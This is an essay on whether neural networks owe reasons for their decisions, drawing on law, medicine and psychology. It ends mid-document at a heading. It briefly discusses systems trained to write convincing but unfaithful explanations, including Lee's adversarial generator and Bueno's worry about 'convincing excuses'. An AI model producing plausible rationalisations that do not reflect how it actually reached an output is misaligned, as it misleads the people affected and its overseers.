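# Should neural networks justify their outputs? Reasons found after the fact and principles drawn from behaviour

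## What it means to ask a neural network for its reasons

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted using examples, rather than on rules that someone wrote. Researchers have built networks to score loan applicants, to decide whether a set of facts amounts to theft and to divide the blame after a car accident. A person who is refused a loan or loses a case because of a network's output will want to know why. People disagree about whether anyone owes that person an answer and what would count as one, partly for legal and ethical reasons and partly because of how networks work.

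### Training on past cases

Training starts from past cases, each paired with the output that the designers want. Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, describes an early legal example by John Hobson and David Slee, who trained a network on the English Theft Act 1968. They represented each set of facts by the presence or absence of concepts from the Act, such as dishonesty or a belief in a legal right to the property, and used the verdict as the desired output.

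The weights are more or less random at first, so the network's early outputs are useless. The training program runs some past cases through the network and measures the error with a loss function, such as the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The new weights are w − ε∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, ∇L(w) is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and ε is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent.

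Nobody writes a rule such as "if the applicant's debts exceed this sum, refuse" into a neural network, and an engineer who printed out every weight would not find one there. Each training case may change a great many weights, and the same weights help decide every other case. In a network like Hobson and Slee's, the inputs and the verdict stand for things a lawyer would recognise, but Aikenhead notes that the layers in between only help map one to the other. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, gives each input its own coefficient in a single formula. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, classes it as inherently understandable to anyone with some expertise, whereas large networks pass the input through so many layers and nonlinear steps that their workings are hard to follow.

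### A vote weighted by similarity

If a network does not apply rules, a natural thought is that it decides by analogy: it treats a new case as it learned to treat similar ones. Aikenhead connects this with the old principle of justice that like cases deserve like treatment. A formula makes the idea exact:

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new case and the xᵢ are the past ones. K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar the new case is to past case i, aᵢ is the positive or negative weight given to past case i, and b is a starting value. The answer is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. Suppose a lender has three past applications on file, b is 0, and aᵢ is +1 if the lender accepted application i and −1 if not.

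| Past case | Similarity to the new case | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |

The total is 0.5, so the lender accepts. The calculation contains no rule about income or debt. However, the result depends heavily on K. If another measure of similarity put the first case at 0.3 instead of 0.9, the total would be −0.1 and the lender would reject the same applicant. Aikenhead illustrates this with cases that share three factors and differ in a fourth. A new case follows the precedent whose fourth factor is more like its own, and counting shared factors cannot determine which precedent that is.

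Programs that use this formula are called kernel machines, and K is the kernel. A person usually chooses K beforehand, so the outputs are fairly easy to explain by pointing to the nearest past cases. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that neural networks are roughly equivalent to kernel machines, whatever their design.

The argument follows the new case through training. When the program shifts the weights to reduce its error on past case xᵢ, the shift also changes what the network would output for x. How much it changes depends on whether the two outputs are sensitive to the same weights. Domingos measures this by the dot product of two gradients (each gradient lists how strongly one output responds to each weight) and adds it up over the whole course of training:

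K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt

Under this measure, called the path kernel, two cases are similar if the adjustments that moved the output on one also tended to move the output on the other. The cases need not look alike. For example, the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs and still be similar. Domingos proved that as the training steps become infinitely small, the finished network's output takes the form of the similarity formula, where b is the output before training and aᵢ is an average of how strongly the error on case i drove the adjustments. The weights are then "effectively a superposition of the training examples".

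The result has needed repairs because, as Domingos conceded, aᵢ and b depend on x, which they do not in an ordinary kernel machine. In the loan example each past case had one fixed vote, and if the votes may change with every new applicant, the formula rules out very little. suzyahyah (2021), a blogger on machine learning, objected that the algebraic step that produces aᵢ would work with any kernel. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also found the dependence hard to interpret and proposed stopping the derivation one step earlier. At each moment of training, the change in the output on x is exactly a similarity-weighted sum, with votes that depend only on the current errors on the past cases. Adding up these changes over the whole of training is less tidy than counting votes once at the end, but it is still a comparison with past cases.

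Real training does not take infinitely small steps either. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, showed that the steps engineers use depart from the idealised path enough to cause significant error, and derived an exact version for networks that sort inputs into classes. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the approximate result to commonly used training methods, for networks smooth enough to meet their assumptions. Their version describes the expected output, with an error that shrinks with the step size.

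Domingos's conclusion that networks only select from features fixed in advance, and do not discover new ways of representing their data, now looks too strong. Guo and colleagues describe a similarity measure that changes during training and depends on the data. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that, for certain problems, a simple two-layer network can learn efficiently whatever the distribution of inputs. To represent what the network learns, a weighted sum of fixed features would need a number of features that grows faster than any polynomial in the network's running time. The path kernel is compatible with this result because training shapes it. But this is awkward for someone who wants reasons, because nobody chose the standard of similarity and could be asked to defend it.

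How much such a person could learn from the formula depends on the size of the problem. Courtois and colleagues tried it on a network that separated points on a circle from points well inside it, and the past cases that the kernel ranked as most similar were roughly those closest by ordinary distance. They then trained a network on rows of 64 positions containing two peaks, to tell whether the middle position lay between the peaks. It classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. The most similar pairs were those that shared exactly one peak, but beyond that the researchers found it very hard to work out how the network separated the classes. For a larger network that filled in the outlines of shapes, they could not compute the kernel at all. That network still behaved as a reasoner by analogy might, scoring 99.8% for overlap with the correct shape on ordinary examples but 51% on a more intricate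 one, although a simple counting rule solves every case.

### Explanation, justification and rationalisation

Suppose a network rejects a loan applicant aged 55. The cause of the output is the entire computation, along with the training behind it. An explanation describes what caused the output, usually selectively. Górski's example is a report that the applicant's age contributed 40% to the rejection. If age did affect the output, it was an operative reason.

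A justification is an account of why the output is right or acceptable, whatever brought it about. The report about age could be accurate and justify nothing, since age may be an improper ground for refusing credit. The applicant's debts, on the other hand, might fully justify a refusal even if the network gave them no weight. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines justification as saying why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it came about. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what a record of a decision must preserve, adopts the same distinction. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), however, counts explanation as one part of justification. It also notes, drawing on legal scholarship, that a person who gives a reason for a decision typically states a rule broader than the decision itself, so a lender who cites debt has also said something about other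 indebted applicants.

Górski relates the distinction to an older one in the philosophy of science, between how a scientist came up with a hypothesis and what supports it. Górski also argues that in credit scoring, a right to explanation is worth little to consumers unless it includes a legal justification. Not everyone would go that far, but the argument shows that someone asking for "reasons" may want to know either how a system reached its output or what supports it, and that a system may supply one without the other.

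A post hoc rationalisation is a reason composed after a decision to make the decision look justified, whether or not the reason played a part in it. Suppose a network rejects an application, and a clerk then opens the file, notices the applicant's debts and writes "refused for excessive debt" without checking whether the debts affected the network's output. The clerk's reason is a post hoc rationalisation. It might still be a good justification, but it misleads the applicant if they take it for an explanation.

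Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use two further terms to grade such accounts. Faithfulness is how accurately an account reflects the process behind a model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They worry most about accounts that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An account can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the model worked.

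Jacovi and Goldberg also regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable, since any account short enough to read leaves something out, and they prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring that degree as an open problem, because researchers must rely on indirect tests whose results can differ between tasks and models. An explanation can have either of the two qualities without the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how it got there.

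### How the dispute arose in law

Lawyers and computer scientists were arguing over most of this by the early 1990s. Most legal software at the time consisted of expert systems, which applied explicit rules to facts that a user typed in. These rules were slow to write and did not settle cases where the law was vague. Aikenhead cites an Australian statute that makes it an offence to carry, when away from home, any article for use in a burglary. The wording alone does not settle whether a toolbox qualifies. Aikenhead also reports that human experts, when faced with many competing factors, often reached a conclusion first and fitted it to their rules afterwards.

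Neural networks seemed to avoid both difficulties, and several teams built them. Lothar Philipps trained one to apportion liability in German car accidents. Given contradictory precedents, it produced a compromise, and Philipps suggested that such a solution could not be wholly unjust. Aikenhead disagreed, pointing out that courts often accept one party's claim outright and reject the other's. On this view, anyone who equates justice with compromise is relying on a theory of justice and needs to defend it.

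The larger problem was that these networks produced their outputs "oracularly" and left the user to guess why. Aikenhead compares them with a human expert who, when asked for the basis of a conclusion, first replies, "It just came to me." When pressed, the expert says that certain factors were present and that they point to this result. When pressed again, the expert offers a rule that this result follows whenever these factors are present. A network could produce similar statements, and Aikenhead thinks they serve well enough as explanation, for a human or a machine, because past experience produced the answer. They may fall short as justification, because the rule only summarizes how earlier cases came out. It will satisfy someone who believes that past decisions are enough to justify a new one, but not someone who wants to know why those decisions were right. Aikenhead leaves open whether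 a network could ever answer that further question.

Aikenhead lists four proposals for getting reasons out of a network. Engineers could extract if-then rules from it, show the user which factors counted for and against the result, show the cases used in training, or have a separate system explain the output afterwards. None had clearly succeeded. Trevor Bench-Capon, who had trained a network on an invented statute, warned that nobody can be sure an extracted rule is correct without already knowing the law. Lists of factors and training cases leave the user to infer why they support the result, and the team behind PROLEXS, a legal expert system with a network inside it, had found both unsatisfactory. The Split Up project, on dividing property after divorce, was studying the use of a separate system, but nobody had yet reported building one.

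By the end of the decade the argument had moved on to legal theory. Critics held that the builders of networks had paid too little attention to how judges decide, though they did not think networks were inherently unsuited to law. In response to the complaint that computers can only apply rules to facts in syllogisms, defenders pointed out that networks learn from examples and that fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, can handle vague standards.

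People disagree about what a neural network's users owe those it affects, and there are four main views. Some think a system that is reliably right needs no reasons. Others accept reasons composed after the output, as long as they justify it. Others accept only operative reasons, meaning those that led to the output, because any other kind leaves the affected person ignorant of what decided the case. A fourth group wants people to infer general principles from a system's decisions as a whole, use them to identify the mistaken ones, and retrain the system to follow those principles.

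## The view that good results are enough and no reasons are owed

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, defended this view in a 2018 interview with Wired. He said that people make up a story when asked to explain a gut decision, and that regulators should judge networks by how they perform. The AI researcher Peter Norvig had made the same point about people a year earlier, in a talk discussed in *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (Peng, 2017). Norvig said that people decide first, and when asked why, "they generate an explanation and that may not be the true explanation".

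If Hinton is right, a lender that uses a network should be able to show how often the network is right and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The lender does not have to tell a rejected applicant what caused the rejection, because a human loan officer's answer would be worth little.

### Why results might be enough

One argument for the view is that a network's workings contain nothing that people would recognise as a reason. Lee (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality*, defines an explanation as "a short algorithm where the well-defined rules are socially agreed upon", meaning a series of logical steps that leads from the facts to the conclusion. It has to be short because people can follow only a few steps at a time. A network may go through billions of arithmetic steps, and a complete list of them would not help anyone decide whether a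 loan refusal was justified. Lee compares networks to fast, intuitive human thinking, for which the only accurate explanation is that millions of neurons fired.

Lee also predicts that a legal right to explanations would backfire. Engineers could train one network to write an explanation for any decision and a second to detect whether a human or a machine wrote it. They could train the two against each other until the explanations became convincing. Given a criminal case file and a verdict, such a system could write an argument for either conviction or acquittal, depending on the verdict.

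Lee's definition is demanding, however. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan may only want to know which facts about them led to the refusal, and that question can have an answer even if no chain of deductions exists. Researchers found, for example, that one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

The argument from medicine is more practical. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same point about paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer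 from returning, until trials showed the theory was false.

The philosopher Alex John London concluded in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes his view that putting explainability first is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests.

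London's condition limits how far the argument reaches. Nobody knows exactly how lithium works, but a legislature wrote the Theft Act and a bank sets its own lending criteria. Decisions in law and lending are supposed to follow from standards that people have chosen, so ignorance of nature doesn't excuse failing to say which standard applied.

Defenders of the view can judge a system's reliability by more than its test score. Buijsman describes a version by Durán and Jongsma, who also consider how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and whether experts regard its outputs as sensible indicators for the decision. A network that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable, however high its test score, because experts do not think that faces indicate criminality. Krishnan argues that auditors can find discrimination by comparing outcomes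 across groups, without knowing how the network works.

### How well people explain their own decisions

Hinton's claim about people rests on a large body of psychology. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by to pick the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

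The shoppers clearly missed something that influenced them. But the researchers had removed every good reason for preferring one pair, so the experiment does not show how often people are wrong when there is a real difference to notice. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often report the right cause when it is obvious and plausible. They thought people did this by applying common-sense theories about what influences choices, rather than by observing their own minds.

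In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers found that participants' explanations for the switched photographs were about as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices.

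This effect is called choice blindness, and it is good evidence that a fluent, confident explanation may be false. It is weaker evidence that the choice was made without a good reason. The man may have had one for picking the first photograph and forgotten it when he saw the second. Nothing was at stake, and unlike a loan officer who has to write a report, he had no need to remember his reasoning.

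Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. They showed the patient a chicken claw that only the left half could see and a snow scene that only the right half could see. From a set of pictures, the patient picked a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The left half, which controls speech, had no access to the snow scene, but the patient immediately explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter".

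If everyone has an interpreter, people's feeling that they know their reasons is weak evidence that they do. However, the surgery had cut this patient's speech off from information it would normally have, and the interpreter may make fewer mistakes when that information is available.

Lee prefers an example from real decisions. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one. Each judge could have given a rational explanation that didn't mention food. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, which may account for part of the pattern. Even if hunger did make the judges stricter, a reason they stated, such as a prisoner's record, could still have decided which requests they granted.

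Together, the experiments support Hinton's view of gut decisions. They provide much less evidence about an official who applies published criteria to a file and writes down the result, because none of the laboratory experiments tested that kind of decision.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people object to unexplained algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Young (2022), who reported their work for the British Psychological Society, notes that nobody requires judges, recruiters and doctors to explain every decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, build an argument on this comparison. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

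1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than the people who make similar decisions.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to insist that the systems become more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to insist on this.

The evidence for the first premise includes the psychology above and some facts about courts. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for support, and appeal courts seldom revisit a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues point out that software can already provide reasons of roughly the kind that people give. A car insurer's system might show a driver how much each factor raised or lowered their predicted risk, or that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night.

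The premise is plausible for hunches, but less convincing where a person's reasons have further effects. The philosopher Uwe Peters objects to the comparison because someone who states a reason can then feel bound to act on it in future. A judge can also answer follow-up questions about a slightly different case.

Hill accepts the first premise and disputes the second. Hill argues that people accept opaque human judgment because the hidden processes behind it are fairly uniform and have a long record. A manager's thinking may be obscure, but it will not lead the manager to turn the universe into paper clips, the standard example of an AI following its instructions with disastrous results. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different goals. They may also discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. A system that gave plausible,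 human-sounding reasons would make this worse by hiding whatever was wrong.

This is a good reason to treat the two differently, although it does not settle how. Someone who cares only about results could accept everything Hill says and ask for much more testing instead of explanations. That works as long as the tests cover the conditions in which the system will fail, but Hill's worry is that nobody knows what those conditions are.

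More basically, the double-standard argument does not show that no reasons are owed. At most, it shows that machines and people should meet the same standard, and people often have to give reasons. Judges write opinions, and many public bodies must explain a refusal. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for a system's internal workings when nobody asks for a brain scan of a judge. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

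### Justifying a system without explaining it

Babic and colleagues accept Hinton's doubts about explanation but think people are still owed a justification. In their view, nobody can reliably explain a complex network's outputs, but the moral question is whether those outputs are justified. They call a system justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

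Babic and colleagues apply this to two medical systems. The first predicts when a patient will die. A network developed at Stanford, for example, uses health records to estimate who will die within three to twelve months. Whether a doctor should tell the patient depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy, and explaining how the network reached its prediction would not settle that. The second system ranks people waiting for donated organs. The ranking should distribute organs fairly, which transparency does not guarantee. They imagine a simple, fully transparent ranking rule that is fair except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, and people would trust this rule less once they understood it.

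Babic and colleagues show what a justification would involve by describing Tom, a patient placed 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. Justifying Tom's place would mean comparing his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years he could expect to gain with those of the other patients, while respecting limits such as a ban on considering race. Suppose the 50 Black patients, including Tom, are all young and healthy apart from their kidneys, the 50 White patients are all older and in poor health, and the system puts every White patient first. It is hard to see what could justify that order. If a coin flip had produced it, somemight defend it as the result of a neutral procedure, though Babic and colleagues doubt that chance is normally a proper way to allocate organs.

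The proposal therefore requires more than accuracy, and it applies to single decisions as well as to the choice of a system. Babic and colleagues think a person may have a right to a justification when a decision is very sensitive or involves scarce resources. Other people could apply for one, much as they might appeal a ruling, and nobody would need one for each trade that an automated trading system makes. Babic and colleagues want humans to provide the justifications because they doubt that a machine can settle conflicts between values.

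One of their own examples suggests that justification sometimes requires explanation. A hospital decides to treat the sickest flu patients first and then discovers that it is refusing Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness fails to detect illness in Black patients. Somebody has to investigate what is causing the refusals to find out which is true.

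Carlos Bueno, in Ribbonfarm's *Justifiable AI* (2018), also prefers justification to explanation but would put the questions to different people. Bueno expects a system that has to explain itself to become good at producing convincing excuses. An explanation that captured everything the system does in a form people could follow would be a simpler version of the same program, so the original would be unnecessary. Peng makes a similar point about training a second system to explain the first, asking why we wouldn't use the second instead if it can predict the outcome and people can understand it.

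Performance figures do not satisfy Bueno either, because nobody can prove how a system will behave in the world before releasing it, and statistics alone rarely satisfy the public or the law. Bueno would instead question the people who designed the system, gathered its training data and decided how to use its answers. Their decisions are small enough to document and understand. A programmer, for example, should have to explain why they trust the system. This would make it much easier to find out who was careless. Tom would still not learn why he is 57th, unless the designers' choices happened to determine his place.

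### What people may be owed in their own case

Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, ask how you would feel if told that an algorithm had found you ineligible for chemotherapy, that nobody could say why, and that the algorithm was rarely wrong. They think most people would find this unsatisfactory, for two reasons. The algorithm may have considered only whether the treatment would prolong life, when the patient cared about quality of life. And if nobody can connect the patient's condition to the decision, the decision may be poorly grounded in this case even if the algorithm is usually right.

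Someone who holds that results are enough can reply that if quality of life matters, developers should include it in what they measure and test. They can also reply that a strong record is itself evidence about the next patient, just as a doctor has grounds for trusting an accurate blood test without knowing the chemistry. The second reply is strong, but it assumes that the next patient doesn't differ in any important way from the people in the test data.

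A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows what can happen when that assumption fails. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Muralidharan and colleagues explain that asthmatics did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed less care would have endangered asthmatics, and the network's average accuracy would not have revealed the danger.

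Defenders of accuracy reply that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die under existing care. They say the mistake would be to use that prediction to answer a different question, and that a trial of that use could reveal the mistake. This is fair, and interpretability is not the only protection. But an accurate network can still rely on an unsound rationale, and somebody has to suspect a problem before they will look at asthmatics separately. In this case, researchers noticed it by examining what a more understandable model had learned.

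Muralidharan and colleagues add that a network with a record of success may be reliable only in conditions like those of its tests, whereas a doctor who understands a patient's illness can adapt when something unexpected happens. Bueno gives the example of Volvo's collision-avoidance software, which had learned from moose and deer. Those animals stay on the ground, and the software misjudged the distance of kangaroos in mid-jump.

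One option is to let the patient choose. A doctor could recommend one treatment and give reasons, then say that an algorithm with a better record than the average clinician recommends another. Muralidharan and colleagues see some merit in this, but an unconscious patient cannot choose, and two patients who need the same bed cannot both decide who gets it. Many others would struggle to weigh the algorithm's record against the doctor's reasons.

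Peng observes that people have ways to hold one another accountable, whereas responsibility for a machine's mistakes is spread across those who sold it, wrote its code and built its models. Peng compares AI to a multinational that avoids tax by "simultaneously having many homes but also having no home at all". Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people have motives that lead them astray, and machines do not need such incentives. But a company can have bad motives even if its software has none, and accountability involves more than punishment. Someone also has to correct the decision, compensate the person it harmed and prevent the error from recurring.

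### What happens to accuracy when people use the system

Buijsman disputes the argument's assumption that a more accurate network leads to better decisions. In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision with the network's advice, and people are bad at judging when to take it. In one experiment, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

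Other people trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. In a study of 758 consultants, GPT-4 improved performance on creative product tasks by 40%. But on business problems that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked alone. A short training session made the loss larger, at 29% compared with 16% for untrained users.

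Someone who thinks good results are enough could take this as a reason to remove the human rather than explain the machine. Buijsman notes that the law often requires human oversight, and that people need to correct a system's mistakes over time. An applicant can challenge a wrong figure in a file without an explanation, but would struggle to challenge the reasoning behind a decision if nobody knows what that reasoning was.

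Explanations are less certain to help than Buijsman's title suggests. Most experiments have found that showing people which features influenced an output does little to improve their decisions. Buijsman responds that these methods also fail to help people understand the system, so they are a poor test of what real understanding would do. In a few studies, explanations designed to make an answer easy to check did reduce overreliance. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers came to depend on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they relied on it just as much after it became less accurate. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, there is no objection to it on those grounds. It may still be objectionable on grounds of autonomy, because people need to know how decisions work to plan around them and speak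 up for themselves.

Buijsman requires the final decision to be explainable, which still lets hospitals and companies use opaque systems in some roles. One system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can explain it from the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a concern from either one led to further tests. A health insurer used AI to score claims, paid those with high scores automatically, and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without the system's help. Anyone whose claim was rejected could get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

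The insurer's arrangement keeps much of the appeal of Hinton's view, since nobody needs reasons for a payment they wanted and regular checks can establish whether the automatic approvals are accurate. But the network still determines whose claims are approved at once and whose wait for an employee, and a customer whose claims always wait might reasonably want to know why.

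## The view that reasons found afterwards are good enough

One can agree with Hinton that people make up their reasons afterwards and still insist that they give reasons. Courts have long worked this way. Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, said so openly in *The Judgment Intuitive*. He wrote that he settled easy cases by rule of thumb, but in hard ones he studied everything both sides had given him, brooded over it and waited for a hunch.

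Hutcheson gave the example of ships that had collided. Each crew swore to its own side's story, and he had found that the best liars often made the most convincing witnesses. He therefore replayed the collision in his mind, placing everyone where their own testimony put them, and rearranged the scene until it made sense. Unlike a guess, a hunch of this kind comes after a lot of work. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) likewise treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides people to the correct path.

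Hutcheson distinguished a judge's decision from the "apologia", his word for the judge's written defence of it. In his account, a judge first senses which side should win, then searches the categories of the law for one that will support that result. Hutcheson found the same view in the work of the legal scholar Max Radin, and added that judges ought to work this way. Both men were legal realists, who doubted that the rules in a judge's opinion had produced the decision.

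### Finding a decision and defending it

Legal theorists call the first stage discovery and the second justification. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* (Rotolo and Sartor, 2023) illustrates the difference with *Dobbs*, the 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives no right to abortion. A causal explanation might mention the majority's politics and religion, and the presidents who appointed them. The majority's justification relied on a method of interpreting the Constitution and on the division of power between the states and the federal government. An opponent of the decision can accept the causal explanation, but has to answer the justification with legal arguments.

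On the view that reasons found afterwards are good enough, a judgment is sound if its published reasons are sound, whatever prompted it. Suppose a judge suspects a witness of lying because the witness resembles a character in a novel, and then finds documents that prove the lie. The judgment is sound because the documents support it, even though the resemblance prompted the suspicion.

Rotolo and Sartor argue that a record of how a decision was reached could not replace a justification, because much of a decision-maker's thinking is unconscious and the rest includes false starts that have no bearing on whether the result is right. They add that reaching a decision and justifying it affect each other. A judge who cannot build a convincing justification may abandon the decision and look for another, so having to write reasons can change the outcome even though they come later.

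### Four problems in one black box

In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply this view to AI. They divide the "black box" problem into four parts (opacity, justification, strangeness and unpredictability) and argue that the first two are not real problems.

Brożek and colleagues extend the comparison behind the double-standard argument, arguing that a judge's mind is much more of a black box than a program that recommends prison sentences. The program's designers know that it looks for patterns in past cases, though not which pattern led to a particular sentence. Psychologists are still trying to find out how a judge's mind detects patterns at all.

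The justification problem arises if a decision counts as rational only when someone can retrace how the system reached it. That requirement rests on the assumption, which Kant shared, that conscious reasoning comes before a decision and gives it authority. Brożek and colleagues reply that most human decisions appear in the mind "as if from nowhere", and that people mostly use argument to defend them later. People still regard many of these decisions as justified. If a judge's decision can be rational even though it arose this way, a machine's can be too, and all that matters is whether someone can defend it afterwards.

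Brożek and colleagues take the other two problems, strangeness and unpredictability, more seriously. AI decisions seem strange because people make sense of each other by attributing beliefs and intentions, and they struggle to attribute these to something they know is a program. Brożek and colleagues doubt that this will change as people get used to AI. Nobody would object to the unpredictability of a needlessly complex network that always added two small numbers correctly, because people would already expect its answers. But people build AI to find things they would have missed, so its most valuable answers will surprise them. Brożek and colleagues think people could accept a surprising answer if they had a simplified description of how the system works and a justification for the result.

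The argument's dismissal of opacity is weaker than its claim about justification. Someone who understands gradient descent knows how a network acquired its weights, but a prisoner wants to know which pattern lengthened their sentence, and Brożek and colleagues concede that the designers cannot say. The claim about justification does not depend on the comparison with brains, because how a decision arose and whether it is right would be separate questions even if human minds were perfectly transparent.

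Brożek and colleagues also outline a system along these lines. An "intuitive" module, probably some form of machine learning, would learn from past cases and propose a decision. A "rational" module, built from explicit legal rules and a logic that allows for exceptions, would then work backwards to find premises that support it. They compare this to the ancient Greek method of analysis, in which a mathematician assumes the result and traces it back to something already known. Without a way to change the decision, the rational module would only rationalise it. So if it found a contradiction, it could veto the decision and have the intuitive module propose another, or the two modules could adjust the decision together.

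### Can a system without motives give reasons?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, have a different objection to comparing networks with brains. They accept that nobody can trace the biochemistry of a decision, but think this is irrelevant because facts about neurons do not count for or against refusing someone a loan. Administrative law requires motivating reasons, which are considerations that the decision-maker believed favoured the decision and acted on. Someone who avoids a cake because they wrongly think it contains milk has a motivating reason, although nothing about the cake justifies avoiding it. Motivating reasons are the human counterpart of a network's operative reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think that people can usually report theirs, whereas inscrutable algorithms do not reveal any.

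Their best example is a 2019 case about the US census. The government wanted to add a question about citizenship and said the answers would help it enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court accepted that the law allowed such a question but sent the decision back because the evidence suggested that enforcing voting rights was not the real reason. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions".

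In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, published in Internet Policy Review, Slosser and Olsen (2025) reply that a reason can justify a decision without having come from a motive. They argue that an official's motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with what makes the decision lawful. The law requires an account of the decision rather than of the person who made it. If motives matter at all, they are the institution's, and officials have to reconstruct them when asked for reasons. A system that did this as well as an official would satisfy the law. Slosser and Olsen suggest judging explanations by something like a Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's.

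The census case is a difficulty for them because the Court asked whether the stated reason was the real one, even though the minister in charge was acting for an institution. Sarid and Ben-Zvi had also anticipated the point about institutions. They say that an official reason is still a motivating reason, presented in the form the law requires.

However, their confidence that people can report their own motives fits poorly with the experiments on stockings and switched photographs. Slosser and Olsen argue that people's difficulty in reporting their motives is one of the main reasons legal systems began to require reviewable decisions. The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to, because Sarid and Ben-Zvi expect inscrutable algorithms to be worth using in many cases and insist only that something is lost each time.

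The proposed test is the least convincing part of Slosser and Olsen's case, because it measures plausibility. Medvedeva's (2025) essay from the same workshop, *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, criticises programs that predict court judgments and write legal reasoning to go with them. Researchers often score the reasoning by how closely its wording resembles a reference text, and have rarely, if ever, checked whether it is legally sound. Medvedeva warns that the results may be "persuasive but legally empty". If readers cannot tell such a text from a judge's writing, that is little evidence that the law supports it.

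### Split Up and the division of property

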